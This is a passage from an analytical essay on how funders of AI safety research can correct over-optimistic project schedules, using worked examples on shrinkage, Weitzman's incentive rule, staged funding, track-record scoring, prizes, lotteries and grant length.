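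A uniform uplift can change the ranking of projects if the funder weighs dates against value. Suppose the chance of finishing before the relevant AI systems arrive halves with every four years of work. One project is estimated to take four years, and the other is worth one and a half times as much but is estimated to take six. At face value, the slower project has slightly more expected value (0.53 against 0.50). After a 50 per cent uplift, the projects take six and nine years, and the quicker one is ahead (0.35 against 0.32). The uplift favours the quicker project because it widens the gap between the two durations. But it doesn't correct for one team's estimates being less reliable than another's.

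### Why funded projects give the wrong correction

Antler and Bachi show that a funder becomes too pessimistic if it calculates the uplift from the projects it has funded. Funders would naturally do this, since those are the projects they can follow to the end.

Their example is an entrepreneur who can carry out projects that cost 0.4 each and earn revenue between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Her estimate of a project's revenue is exactly right in 60 per cent of cases, and in the rest it is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the project. She doesn't know this, so she looks up past projects, calculates how far the estimates exceeded the revenues on average, and subtracts that amount from every new estimate.

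At first she takes the estimates at face value and accepts everything from 0.40 up. The accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.70 but earn 0.62, because 40 per cent of the estimates were random and those projects earn 0.50 on average. She concludes that the estimates are 0.08 too high and raises her threshold to 0.48. The projects above that threshold fall short by 0.096, so she raises it again. The process settles at 0.50, where accepted projects have an average estimate of 0.75 and earn 0.65, so the shortfall of 0.10 matches her correction.

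The correct threshold is 0.33. A project with that estimate earns 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40 on average, which is what it costs. The entrepreneur rejects every project with an estimate between 0.33 and 0.50, or one project in six, although these would earn 0.45 on average.

If she had recorded the estimates and revenues of all projects, including those she rejected, she would have found no average error and left her threshold at 0.40. That is still too high, because high estimates are too high and low estimates are too low, and no single correction can fix both. But in this example a threshold of 0.40 loses about 1 per cent of the profit she could have made, while 0.50 loses about 6 per cent, so she would have done better to ignore her record than to correct from it in this way.

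Learning from better decision makers would not fix her mistake. Even if everyone behind the earlier projects had known the odds and used the right threshold, their record would still show a shortfall of about 0.07, and she would demand 0.47. Antler and Bachi suggest such mistakes may help explain why firms often demand returns far above their cost of capital. Jehiel's investors also learned only from projects that somebody had started, but they made the opposite mistake because they asked how projects that looked like theirs had turned out, not how far the estimates had been wrong.

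The same thing happens with schedules. In the earlier pool of honest proposals, a funder that wants projects expected to take at most six and a half years should accept stated schedules of up to five years. If it instead corrects each schedule by the average overrun of the projects it funded, it will end up adding about 2.3 years and rejecting any stated schedule over 4.2 years. It will then fund about 3.5 per cent of the proposals instead of 8 per cent.

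### Learning from rejected proposals

Antler and Bachi point out that the entrepreneur could decide well from her selected record if she looked at how much projects with each estimate had earned, instead of subtracting the same amount from every estimate. Similarly, a funder can plot how long projects took against their stated schedules and fit a straight line. In the pool, the line has a slope of 0.5, so projects with stated schedules one year shorter finish only half a year sooner on average. The slope equals α, the weight on the stated estimate in the shrinkage formula.

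If the funder had chosen by schedule alone, its funded projects would lie around the same line as the rest. But the funder could learn little about the slope from them, because they all promised similar dates. With 30 finished projects from the top tenth of the pool, it could conclude only that the slope was probably between 0.05 and 0.95. Thirty projects from the whole pool would narrow that range to between 0.3 and 0.7.

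Real funders also consider things other than the proposed schedule, which can bend the line relating proposed to actual durations. If a panel funds projects with long schedules only when it knows the team is unusually quick, long schedules will look more pessimistic than they are.

Funders should keep the stated schedules of rejected proposals and try to learn what happened to the projects. They could ask applicants, when they apply, to agree to answer one question a year about whether the work has started and whether it has finished. This record would be incomplete, because many rejected projects never start and those that find money elsewhere are probably better than average. But the schedules are useful even without the outcomes, because someone who sees only the funded ones will think unusually short schedules are normal.

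### One schedule corrected

Suppose the funder finds that the first team in the opening example, which promised four years, belongs to a class that averages eight years, with the same spreads as the earlier pool. Shrinkage then raises the team's estimate from four years to six, and its chance of finishing in time falls from 60 to 40 per cent.

If the funder also has to pay for the two extra years, the project costs 50% more, so its expected value per dollar falls by more than half.

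The correction also changes the ranking if the second team, which promised five years, has usually finished close to its dates. If its estimate is as accurate as the better one in the earlier shrinkage example, its corrected schedule is 5.6 years, and its work has a 44 per cent chance of arriving in time. That puts it above the first team, whereas a uniform uplift would have kept it below.

At first, funders will have to guess both the class average and the weight. The table shows the corrected schedule for a project promised in four years under different guesses, and the chance that its results arrive in time if each additional year lowers that chance by ten percentage points.

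| Class average | Weight of 0.75 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 4.5 years, 55% | 5.0 years, 50% | 5.5 years, 45% |
| 8 years | 5.0 years, 50% | 6.0 years, 40% | 7.0 years, 30% |
| 10 years | 5.5 years, 45% | 7.0 years, 30% | 8.5 years, 15% |

The chance ranges from 15 to 55 per cent, depending on the guesses. It is below 60 per cent in every case, so a funder that is unsure which guesses to use still has reason not to take the promise at face value.

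### Asking for better estimates

Spending an extra hour on the schedule of each grant would take little of Coefficient Giving's time, even though it has little to spare for new procedures. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is also launching Project Tailwind to encourage more ambitious AI safety initiatives, some of which may be long shots. At its 2025 pace, the 226 grants and 70 staff in the *bulletin* come to about three grants per person per year, so the extra hour per grant would take each person about three hours a year.

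The funder first has to define "finished". *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reviews long-range forecasts and finds that people often state them too imprecisely for anyone to judge their accuracy. "Substantial progress on safety proofs by 2030" is too imprecise in this way. The funder could instead specify "a published proof, checked by a computer, that a model of a stated size never takes a listed action" and attach a date to it. A team that later narrows the claim then can't easily pretend to have met the original goal.

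Applicants can then give two dates, one they are 50 per cent sure of meeting and one they are 80 per cent sure of meeting. The dates show whether "four years" was a best case or a best guess, and the gap between them shows how noisy the estimate is. If errors follow a bell curve, the 80 per cent date is 0.84 standard deviations after the 50 per cent date. A team that gives 4 and 6.5 years therefore has an implied error of about 3 years, and one that gives 5 and 5.6 years has an implied error of about 0.75. These match the errors in the earlier shrinkage example, so the funder should expect the team that promised five years to finish first.

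The funder can't assume that the gap between the two dates reflects the team's real uncertainty, though. More than half of the students in Buehler and colleagues' study missed even their worst-case dates. An overconfident team sets its two dates close together, and the formula then gives the team's estimate more weight. Until a funder has checked how often applicants meet their 80 per cent dates, it should use the usual error for the class and treat an unusually narrow range as a reason to ask questions.

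A second estimate should come from someone who gains nothing from the grant, such as a researcher in a neighbouring field or a programme officer who isn't recommending it. That person should write down a date before seeing the applicant's, so that the applicant's date doesn't influence theirs. Buehler and colleagues found that people overestimate how long others will take, so the outsider's date may be too late. If the applicant says four years, the outsider says seven and the class average is eight, and all three are equally uncertain with independent errors, the best combined estimate is their average, about 6.3 years. If the outsider knows less about the work, their estimate should get less weight.

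The applicant's own history may be the easiest evidence to get. A funder can ask for the promised and actual finish dates of the team's last three projects and check them against the old proposals. Suppose a team's personal leaning and its one-off errors are equally large on average, as in the earlier example of habitual optimists. If its last three projects each ran two years late, the funder should expect about a year and a half of that delay to recur. This is slightly too harsh if all three won competitions that favoured short schedules, for the same reason that funded projects mislead Antler and Bachi's entrepreneur, so the funder should also ask about projects that it or others turned down. First-time applicants have no such history, so the funder should move their schedules further towards the class average.

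## How funders could make a realistic schedule pay

Correcting applicants' estimates is enough if they believe their own schedules. But an applicant who shortens her schedule on purpose can shorten it further once she learns how much time the funder adds. To prevent this, the funder has to penalize false dates or make sure that a short schedule gives her no advantage.

### Paying for an accurate date

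The best-known payment rule for rewarding realistic forecasts comes from Soviet factories. Their managers, unlike researchers who promise too much, understated what they could produce because a low target was easier to beat. In 1971 planners introduced a new bonus formula, which Martin Weitzman analysed in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Planners suggest a target and a bonus, and the factory may then choose a higher or lower target, which raises or lowers the bonus. The factory then gains a little for each unit it produces above its chosen target and loses more for each unit below.

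A research funder could apply the same rule to months. Suppose the award starts from a fixed sum A and falls by 2 units for every month in the promised schedule T. It then rises by 1 unit for each month the team finishes early, and falls by 6 for each month it finishes late. If the work takes t months:

award = A − 2T + (T − t), if the team finishes by T

award = A − 2T − 6(t − T), if it finishes later

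A team that knows its project will take 48 months should promise 48, which costs it 96 units. Promising 36 would cost 144 units (72 for the promise plus 72 for finishing late), and promising 60 would cost 108 (120 for the promise minus 12 for finishing early).

Most teams don't know in advance when they will finish. Suppose a team has a chance F of finishing by the date it is considering, and it moves that date back by a month. It loses 2 units for promising a later date. If it would have met the old date, it gets 1 unit back for finishing a month earlier relative to its promise, a net loss of 1. If it would have missed the old date, it saves 6 units, a net gain of 4. On average the extra month is worth 4 × (1 − F) − F, or 4 − 5F, which is positive until F reaches 0.8. The team therefore does best by promising the date it is 80 per cent sure of meeting.

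In Weitzman's general formula, the chance of meeting the best promise is (late rate − promise rate) / (late rate − early rate), which here is (6 − 2) / (6 − 1), or 80 per cent. Only the relative sizes of the rates matter, so dividing all three by ten does not change the best promise. With early, promise and late rates of 1, 2 and 3, the team's best promise would be the date it is 50 per cent sure of meeting.

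The table applies the rule to the team from the previous section that gave five years as its 50 per cent date and 5.6 years as its 80 per cent date.

| Promise | Chance of meeting it | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 9% | 170 units |
| 5 years | 50% | 138 units |
| 5.6 years | 80% | 133 units |
| 6 years | 91% | 134 units |
| 7 years | Over 99% | 144 units |

Padding the schedule by a few months costs almost nothing, while cutting it to four years costs 37 units.

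The rule does little about sincere optimism. Suppose a team's project will take about six years, but the team honestly expects four, with the same spread as above. It promises 4.6 years and expects to lose 109 units, but loses about 210. A realistic team with the same project would promise 6.6 years and lose 157. Because optimists expect smaller deductions, they are also the most eager to sign up.

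Competition is a bigger difficulty, because a grant applicant who names a late date may get nothing, whereas a Soviet factory got some bonus whatever target it chose. If promising four years instead of 5.6 raises her chance of winning from 10 to 15 per cent, a loss of 37 units deters her only if the grant is worth less than about 110 units to her. To deter her when the grant is worth $5 million, a unit would have to be about $45,000, so each late month would cost her $270,000. That is more than three times the monthly spending of a project that costs $1 million a year. A small research group would go bankrupt, probably while it was still paying staff to finish the work.

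Fear of such a loss would also make the team's date less informative. Weitzman shows that risk-averse managers promise less than the formula implies, so the funder would know only that the team is at least 80 per cent sure of its date.

In a mild version, the team would name its date after winning the grant, when a short date no longer helps it, and the funder would take deductions only from a bonus. With a bonus of $100,000 and $500 per unit, each late month costs the team $3,000. The five-year team would still promise a date it is about 78 per cent sure of meeting. This works less well for projects that could run very late. A team that gives four years as its 50 per cent date and 6.5 years as its 80 per cent date could easily lose the whole bonus, and further delay would then cost it nothing. Its best choice is to promise about 4.7 years, which it has only a 59 per cent chance of meeting.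 The funder also has to choose its grantees before it knows their dates.

Teams can also meet a date by delivering less. Weitzman considers managers who can make up a shortfall through extra effort. If the effort costs less than the penalty, they make it, and its cost replaces the penalty in the formula. Research teams can easily do the same by narrowing the claim. If narrowing costs a team 3 units for each month saved, the team does best to promise a date it has only a 50 per cent chance of meeting with the full claim. If narrowing costs less than 2 units, the team does best to promise the shortest schedule it can and then narrow the claim to fit.

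Weitzman's three rates should reflect what dates are worth to the planner. If nobody plans around a team's date, a month's delay does the same harm whether or not anyone expected it. The three rates should then be equal, and the payment would no longer depend on the date the team promised. A funder therefore has reason to pay for an accurate date only if it, or someone else, will act on that date.

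There is little evidence that the rule works in practice. Weitzman withheld judgment on the reform, although he thought it clever and suggested a similar contract for a US government project such as a pilot nuclear reactor. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides, says the reform failed because of the ratchet effect, in which planners responded to a good year by raising the next year's target. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, a comment on Weitzman's paper, Snowberger (1977) began to analyse this interaction over two periods. A research team could face the same problem if finishing early led the funder to expect shorter schedules, and it might then hold back a finished safety method until the promised date.

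### Money in stages

Staged funding pays for one part of a project at a time and lets the funder stop at agreed points. This limits how much a funder can lose on an unrealistically short schedule, whatever the reason for it, because the applicant initially gets, for example, one year of funding instead of four. It also reduces the harm from the optimizer's curse, because the funder decides again whether to support the project after learning more.

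The gain from stopping teams that miss a milestone depends on how much more often slow teams miss it than quick ones. Suppose a funder supports ten teams at $1 million a year each, and five will finish in four years and five in eight. A quick team has an 80 per cent chance of reaching its first-year milestone, and a slow one has a 30 per cent chance. Funding all ten for four years costs $40 million, or $8 million per quick team. If the funder instead stops every team that misses the milestone, on average it spends $26.5 million and keeps four of the five quick teams, at about $6.6 million each.

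The same rule works very badly when misses are mostly bad luck. The safety proof described earlier needs three successive results, each with an even chance of arriving in any year. A team that misses its first milestone still has an average of six years to go, the same as at the start, so the funder learns nothing about the team from the miss. If the funder stops at every miss, only one such project in eight survives, though all would have eventually succeeded. Allowing two years for each step raises the share to 42 per cent.

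The most direct evidence comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy technology, whose staff can shorten, extend or abandon projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data in *Know when to fold 'em* and found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Staff may have cut projects that were already weak, or the cuts may have weakened them, and short-term results are a poor measure of high-risk projects. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder accepts high risk at the outset. But if staff respond to a slow project by extending it, applicants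 lose less by proposing too short a schedule.

The National Academies' review *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* cites a theory by the economist Gustavo Manso that supports the distinction between slow teams and unlucky ones. In this theory, strict termination suits work that improves a known technology, while a search for new ones needs tolerance of early failure and a long horizon. After Tony Tether took over DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in 2001, it tightened its milestones and terminated projects that missed them. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports that the share of DARPA's funding that went to academic researchers halved over the same period. The agency was also moving towards applied military work, so the milestones may not be the cause of the drop.

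A recent example in AI safety is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that develops mathematical guarantees for AI systems. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals for a single £18 million award to develop machine learning capabilities. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, towards milestones it had proposed and then agreed with ARIA at the start.

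In November 2025 the agency cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the capabilities the award was meant to produce. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen, but he hadn't considered stopping until a colleague suggested it. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis, that the £18 million went to the programme's software tools instead.

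The forecast of AI progress had changed, and no correction to an applicant's schedule would have caught that. No applicant had missed a date. A funder that had committed the £18 million two years earlier would have found it much harder to move the money. The drawback of staging was that applicants had spent months on proposals that led nowhere, though the agency had paid them for the work.

The programme's £20 million cybersecurity call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), uses much shorter stages. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a piece of software, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results and agree the next target. A team that reaches a clear turning point may get more money. Funders can see delays within weeks, and because the target changes every two months, applicants gain little by exaggerating what they can do in a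 year. But each cycle has to produce something others can test, such as a software component, and a group stuck on one hard theorem may have nothing to show for a year.

### Scoring past estimates

A funder can also penalize lateness without fines by weighing the accuracy of a team's past estimates when the team applies again. Carnehl and colleagues call the general practice retrospective evaluation. In the earlier example, the applicant was tempted to shorten her schedule unless being late would cost her more than a third of the grant's value. Suppose a follow-on grant is worth as much as the first. If a bad record cuts her chance of renewal from 60 to 20 per cent, her expected loss is 40 per cent of a grant, which is enough to deter her. If it cuts her chance only to 40 per cent, her expected loss is 20 per cent, which is too little.

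The record should reward accuracy, so that a team that promised eight years and took eight does well. The Brier score has this property. If a team believes it has a chance p of reaching a milestone by a certain date but claims a chance q, its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A lower score is better, so the team does best by setting q, the probability it claims, equal to p, the probability it believes. A team that believes 40 per cent but claims 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.28, compared with 0.24 if it claims 40 per cent.

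The term p(1 − p) remains however honest the team is. It is 0.09 for a milestone with a 90 per cent chance and 0.25 for one with a 50 per cent chance, so a funder that compares raw scores will favour routine work. The funder should compare each score with that of a base-rate forecast for the same milestone. It should also choose some of the milestones itself, or teams will pick the ones they are certain to reach.

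Track records take a long time to become informative. Suppose a team claims a 60 per cent chance of reaching each of ten milestones and reaches four. That result is only 2.25 times as likely if the real chance was 40 per cent as if it was 60 per cent. A funder that started out thinking the two figures equally likely should now be 69 per cent sure of the lower one. Most alignment teams will not have ten scored milestones for years.

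An applicant may stay too optimistic even after seeing the record, as Huffman and colleagues found with managers, so the funder still has to correct the next estimate itself. It should also avoid demanding ever shorter schedules from teams that finish early, or it will recreate the Soviet ratchet.

### Paying for results

Prizes avoid the problem by paying only for finished work. Carnehl and colleagues give the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles received in 1997. Entrants did not have to promise a completion date, so they could not gain by promising an earlier one. The optimizer's curse also has little effect, since the judges assess a result instead of a forecast. A funder can reward speed without asking for a schedule by reducing the prize each year in line with the falling value of a late method.

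With a prize, the researchers bear the risk instead of the funder. If a project costs $4 million and has a 10 per cent chance of success, a risk-neutral team needs a $40 million prize to break even. A team whose leader puts the chance at 18 per cent would enter for about $22 million. Prizes therefore attract the optimistic teams that long shots depend on, and those teams bear the losses from their overoptimism.

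Few non-profit groups can pay four years of salaries in advance. An investor could lend them the money against the prize, but would want to know when it would be repaid, so the team would again have a reason to name an early date.

Prizes also need a goal that judges can tell has been met. A published proof about a specified model would qualify, but "solving alignment" is too vague. Carnehl and colleagues think a grant may be the better incentive when the goal is vague. Retroactive funding avoids the need to define a goal in advance by paying for work that has already turned out to be valuable, but researchers then have to guess what a future funder will value and whether it will still have money. A funder could compromise by paying most of the costs through a grant and adding a bonus for a useful result.

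Rewarding whoever finishes first may also lower quality. Carnehl and colleagues cite evidence from structural biology, the study of molecules' shapes, that projects with more recognition at stake are finished faster but to a lower standard. If developers relied on a rushed safety method with a hidden flaw, it could be more dangerous than a method that arrived late.

### Drawing lots above a quality bar

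In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Once a proposal passes review, a shorter schedule doesn't improve its chance. The table compares three ways of funding one proposal in ten from the earlier pool of honest applicants, assuming the funder judges by schedule alone. The last column gives the share of the grant's value that an applicant must expect to lose for being late before cutting a year from her schedule is no longer worthwhile.

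| Rule | Average stated schedule | Average true duration | Loss needed to deter a one-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund the best tenth | 4.3 years | 6.1 years | 52% |
| Draw from the best half | 6.3 years | 7.2 years | 27% |
| Draw from the best nine-tenths | 7.6 years | 7.8 years | 6% |

Choosing winners by lottery from the best half cuts the average overrun from 1.8 years to 0.9, but the winning projects take about a year longer. If applicants are honest, shrinkage works better, because it removes the funder's surprise and keeps the quicker projects. A lottery makes sense only if exaggeration has made the ranking nearly worthless, or if reviewing is very expensive.

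Lotteries also appeal to critics who think researchers waste time polishing proposals. Myers reports that scientists estimate about 38 per cent of the time they spend preparing federal proposals contributes directly to their scholarship, so a lottery that discourages preparation could lose some useful work. In alignment, the random draw itself may do more harm. If one agenda above the bar is worth ten times as much as another, a funder that chooses between them by chance ignores whatever its reviewers know about the difference.

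### Longer grants and unscored schedules

Some schedules are short because the grant is short. If a project needs eight years and the funder offers four-year grants, the applicant has to compress the plan, describe only half of it or look for funding elsewhere. A longer grant removes that pressure and may also change how people work.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed professors at major US universities. They offered each professor a hypothetical grant, with the amount and duration set at random, and asked how it would change their research strategy, including whether they would take on riskier projects or work faster. Longer grants reduced the focus on speed among all researchers, and so did larger ones, which suggests to Myers and Tham that scientists race partly to secure resources. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

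Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 per cent shifted the probability that professors would choose a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The answers were about an imaginary windfall, so they don't show what applicants would write in a competition. On average, professors would give up about $50,000 of a grant to extend it by a year, and they valued a 1 per cent increase in money nearly four times as highly as a 1 per cent increase in time. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design probably affects who applies more than what winners do.

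Many alignment researchers work outside universities and have no tenure, so longer grants may not make them bolder. Less focus on speed could lead to more honest schedules and more careful work, but it could also mean that alignment methods arrive too late. A longer grant also commits the funder based on its earliest and least reliable estimate, unless the grant includes stopping points.

A funder could keep its grants as they are and leave the schedule out of the scoring. Applicants would gain nothing from a short date, and the optimizer's curse would no longer favour schedules that are too short by accident. But the funder would also stop selecting for quicker projects. In the pool above, the average winner would take 8 years instead of 6.1, and if each year of delay lowers the chance of arriving in time by ten percentage points, that chance falls by 19 points. The funder could avoid part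 of this drop by scoring an outsider's estimate in place of the applicant's. It would also have to hide the budget from whoever scores the proposal, since six years of salaries would reveal the schedule.

### Side effects on long shots and small funders

| Mechanism | What it addresses | Evidence | How it can backfire | Work for the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule | Deliberate understatement | Weitzman's theory; doubtful record in Soviet factories | Narrowed claims, ruinous penalties | Moderate |
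| Staged funding | Limits the cost of all three causes | Goldstein and Kearney's data; ARIA's change of course | Ends unlucky long shots | High |
| Scored record | Deliberate understatement, habitual optimism | Mostly theory | Easy milestones, results held back | Small but lasts for years |
| Prizes | Deliberate understatement, optimizer's curse | The Wolfskehl Prize; signs of racing in biology | Shuts out teams without savings | Low until someone claims one |
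| Partial lottery | Deliberate understatement, optimizer's curse | Mostly theory | Good projects lose by chance | Low |
| Longer grants | Pressure to fit the grant's length | Myers and Tham's survey, with small effects | Slower work, longer commitments | Low |
| Unscored schedules | Deliberate understatement, optimizer's curse | None direct | Ignores urgency | Low |

Penalties for lateness encourage padding, as the payment rule shows. Padding does limited harm if the funder knows about it. But if the funder mistakes the five-year team's 80 per cent date of 5.6 years for a best guess, it will estimate the chance of arriving in time as 44 per cent instead of 50. The funder can avoid this mistake by also asking for the 50 per cent date.

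Timid goals are a more serious problem for long shots. Under the payment rule, a project that averages five years with a spread of nine months loses 133 units, while one with the same average and a spread of three years loses 170. The extra 37 units are a penalty for uncertainty, which is normal for long shots. Strict milestones and raw scores also penalise uncertainty. A funder could offset this by paying long shots a larger fixed sum or by scoring them only against one another.

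Heavy penalties attract optimists and then ruin them, which removes people who might have kept a difficult research agenda going. Staged funding lets optimists start while limiting the losses from their mistakes.

Staging takes the most staff time. ARPA-E reviews its projects every quarter, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. At Coefficient Giving's 2025 pace of about three new grants per person per year, each person handling two-year grants would follow six or seven projects and hold about 26 quarterly reviews a year. At half a day each, the reviews would take each person 13 working days a year, which a funder with two employees and 40 grants could not spare.

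Staged funding also fails if the reviewers leave. The US Energy Department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations had committed over $18 billion to about 100 projects, and used phased funding with independent assessments to keep its staff from favouring their own projects. Between January and June 2025 it lost 85 per cent of its staff, including everyone who carried out those assessments, according to GAO.
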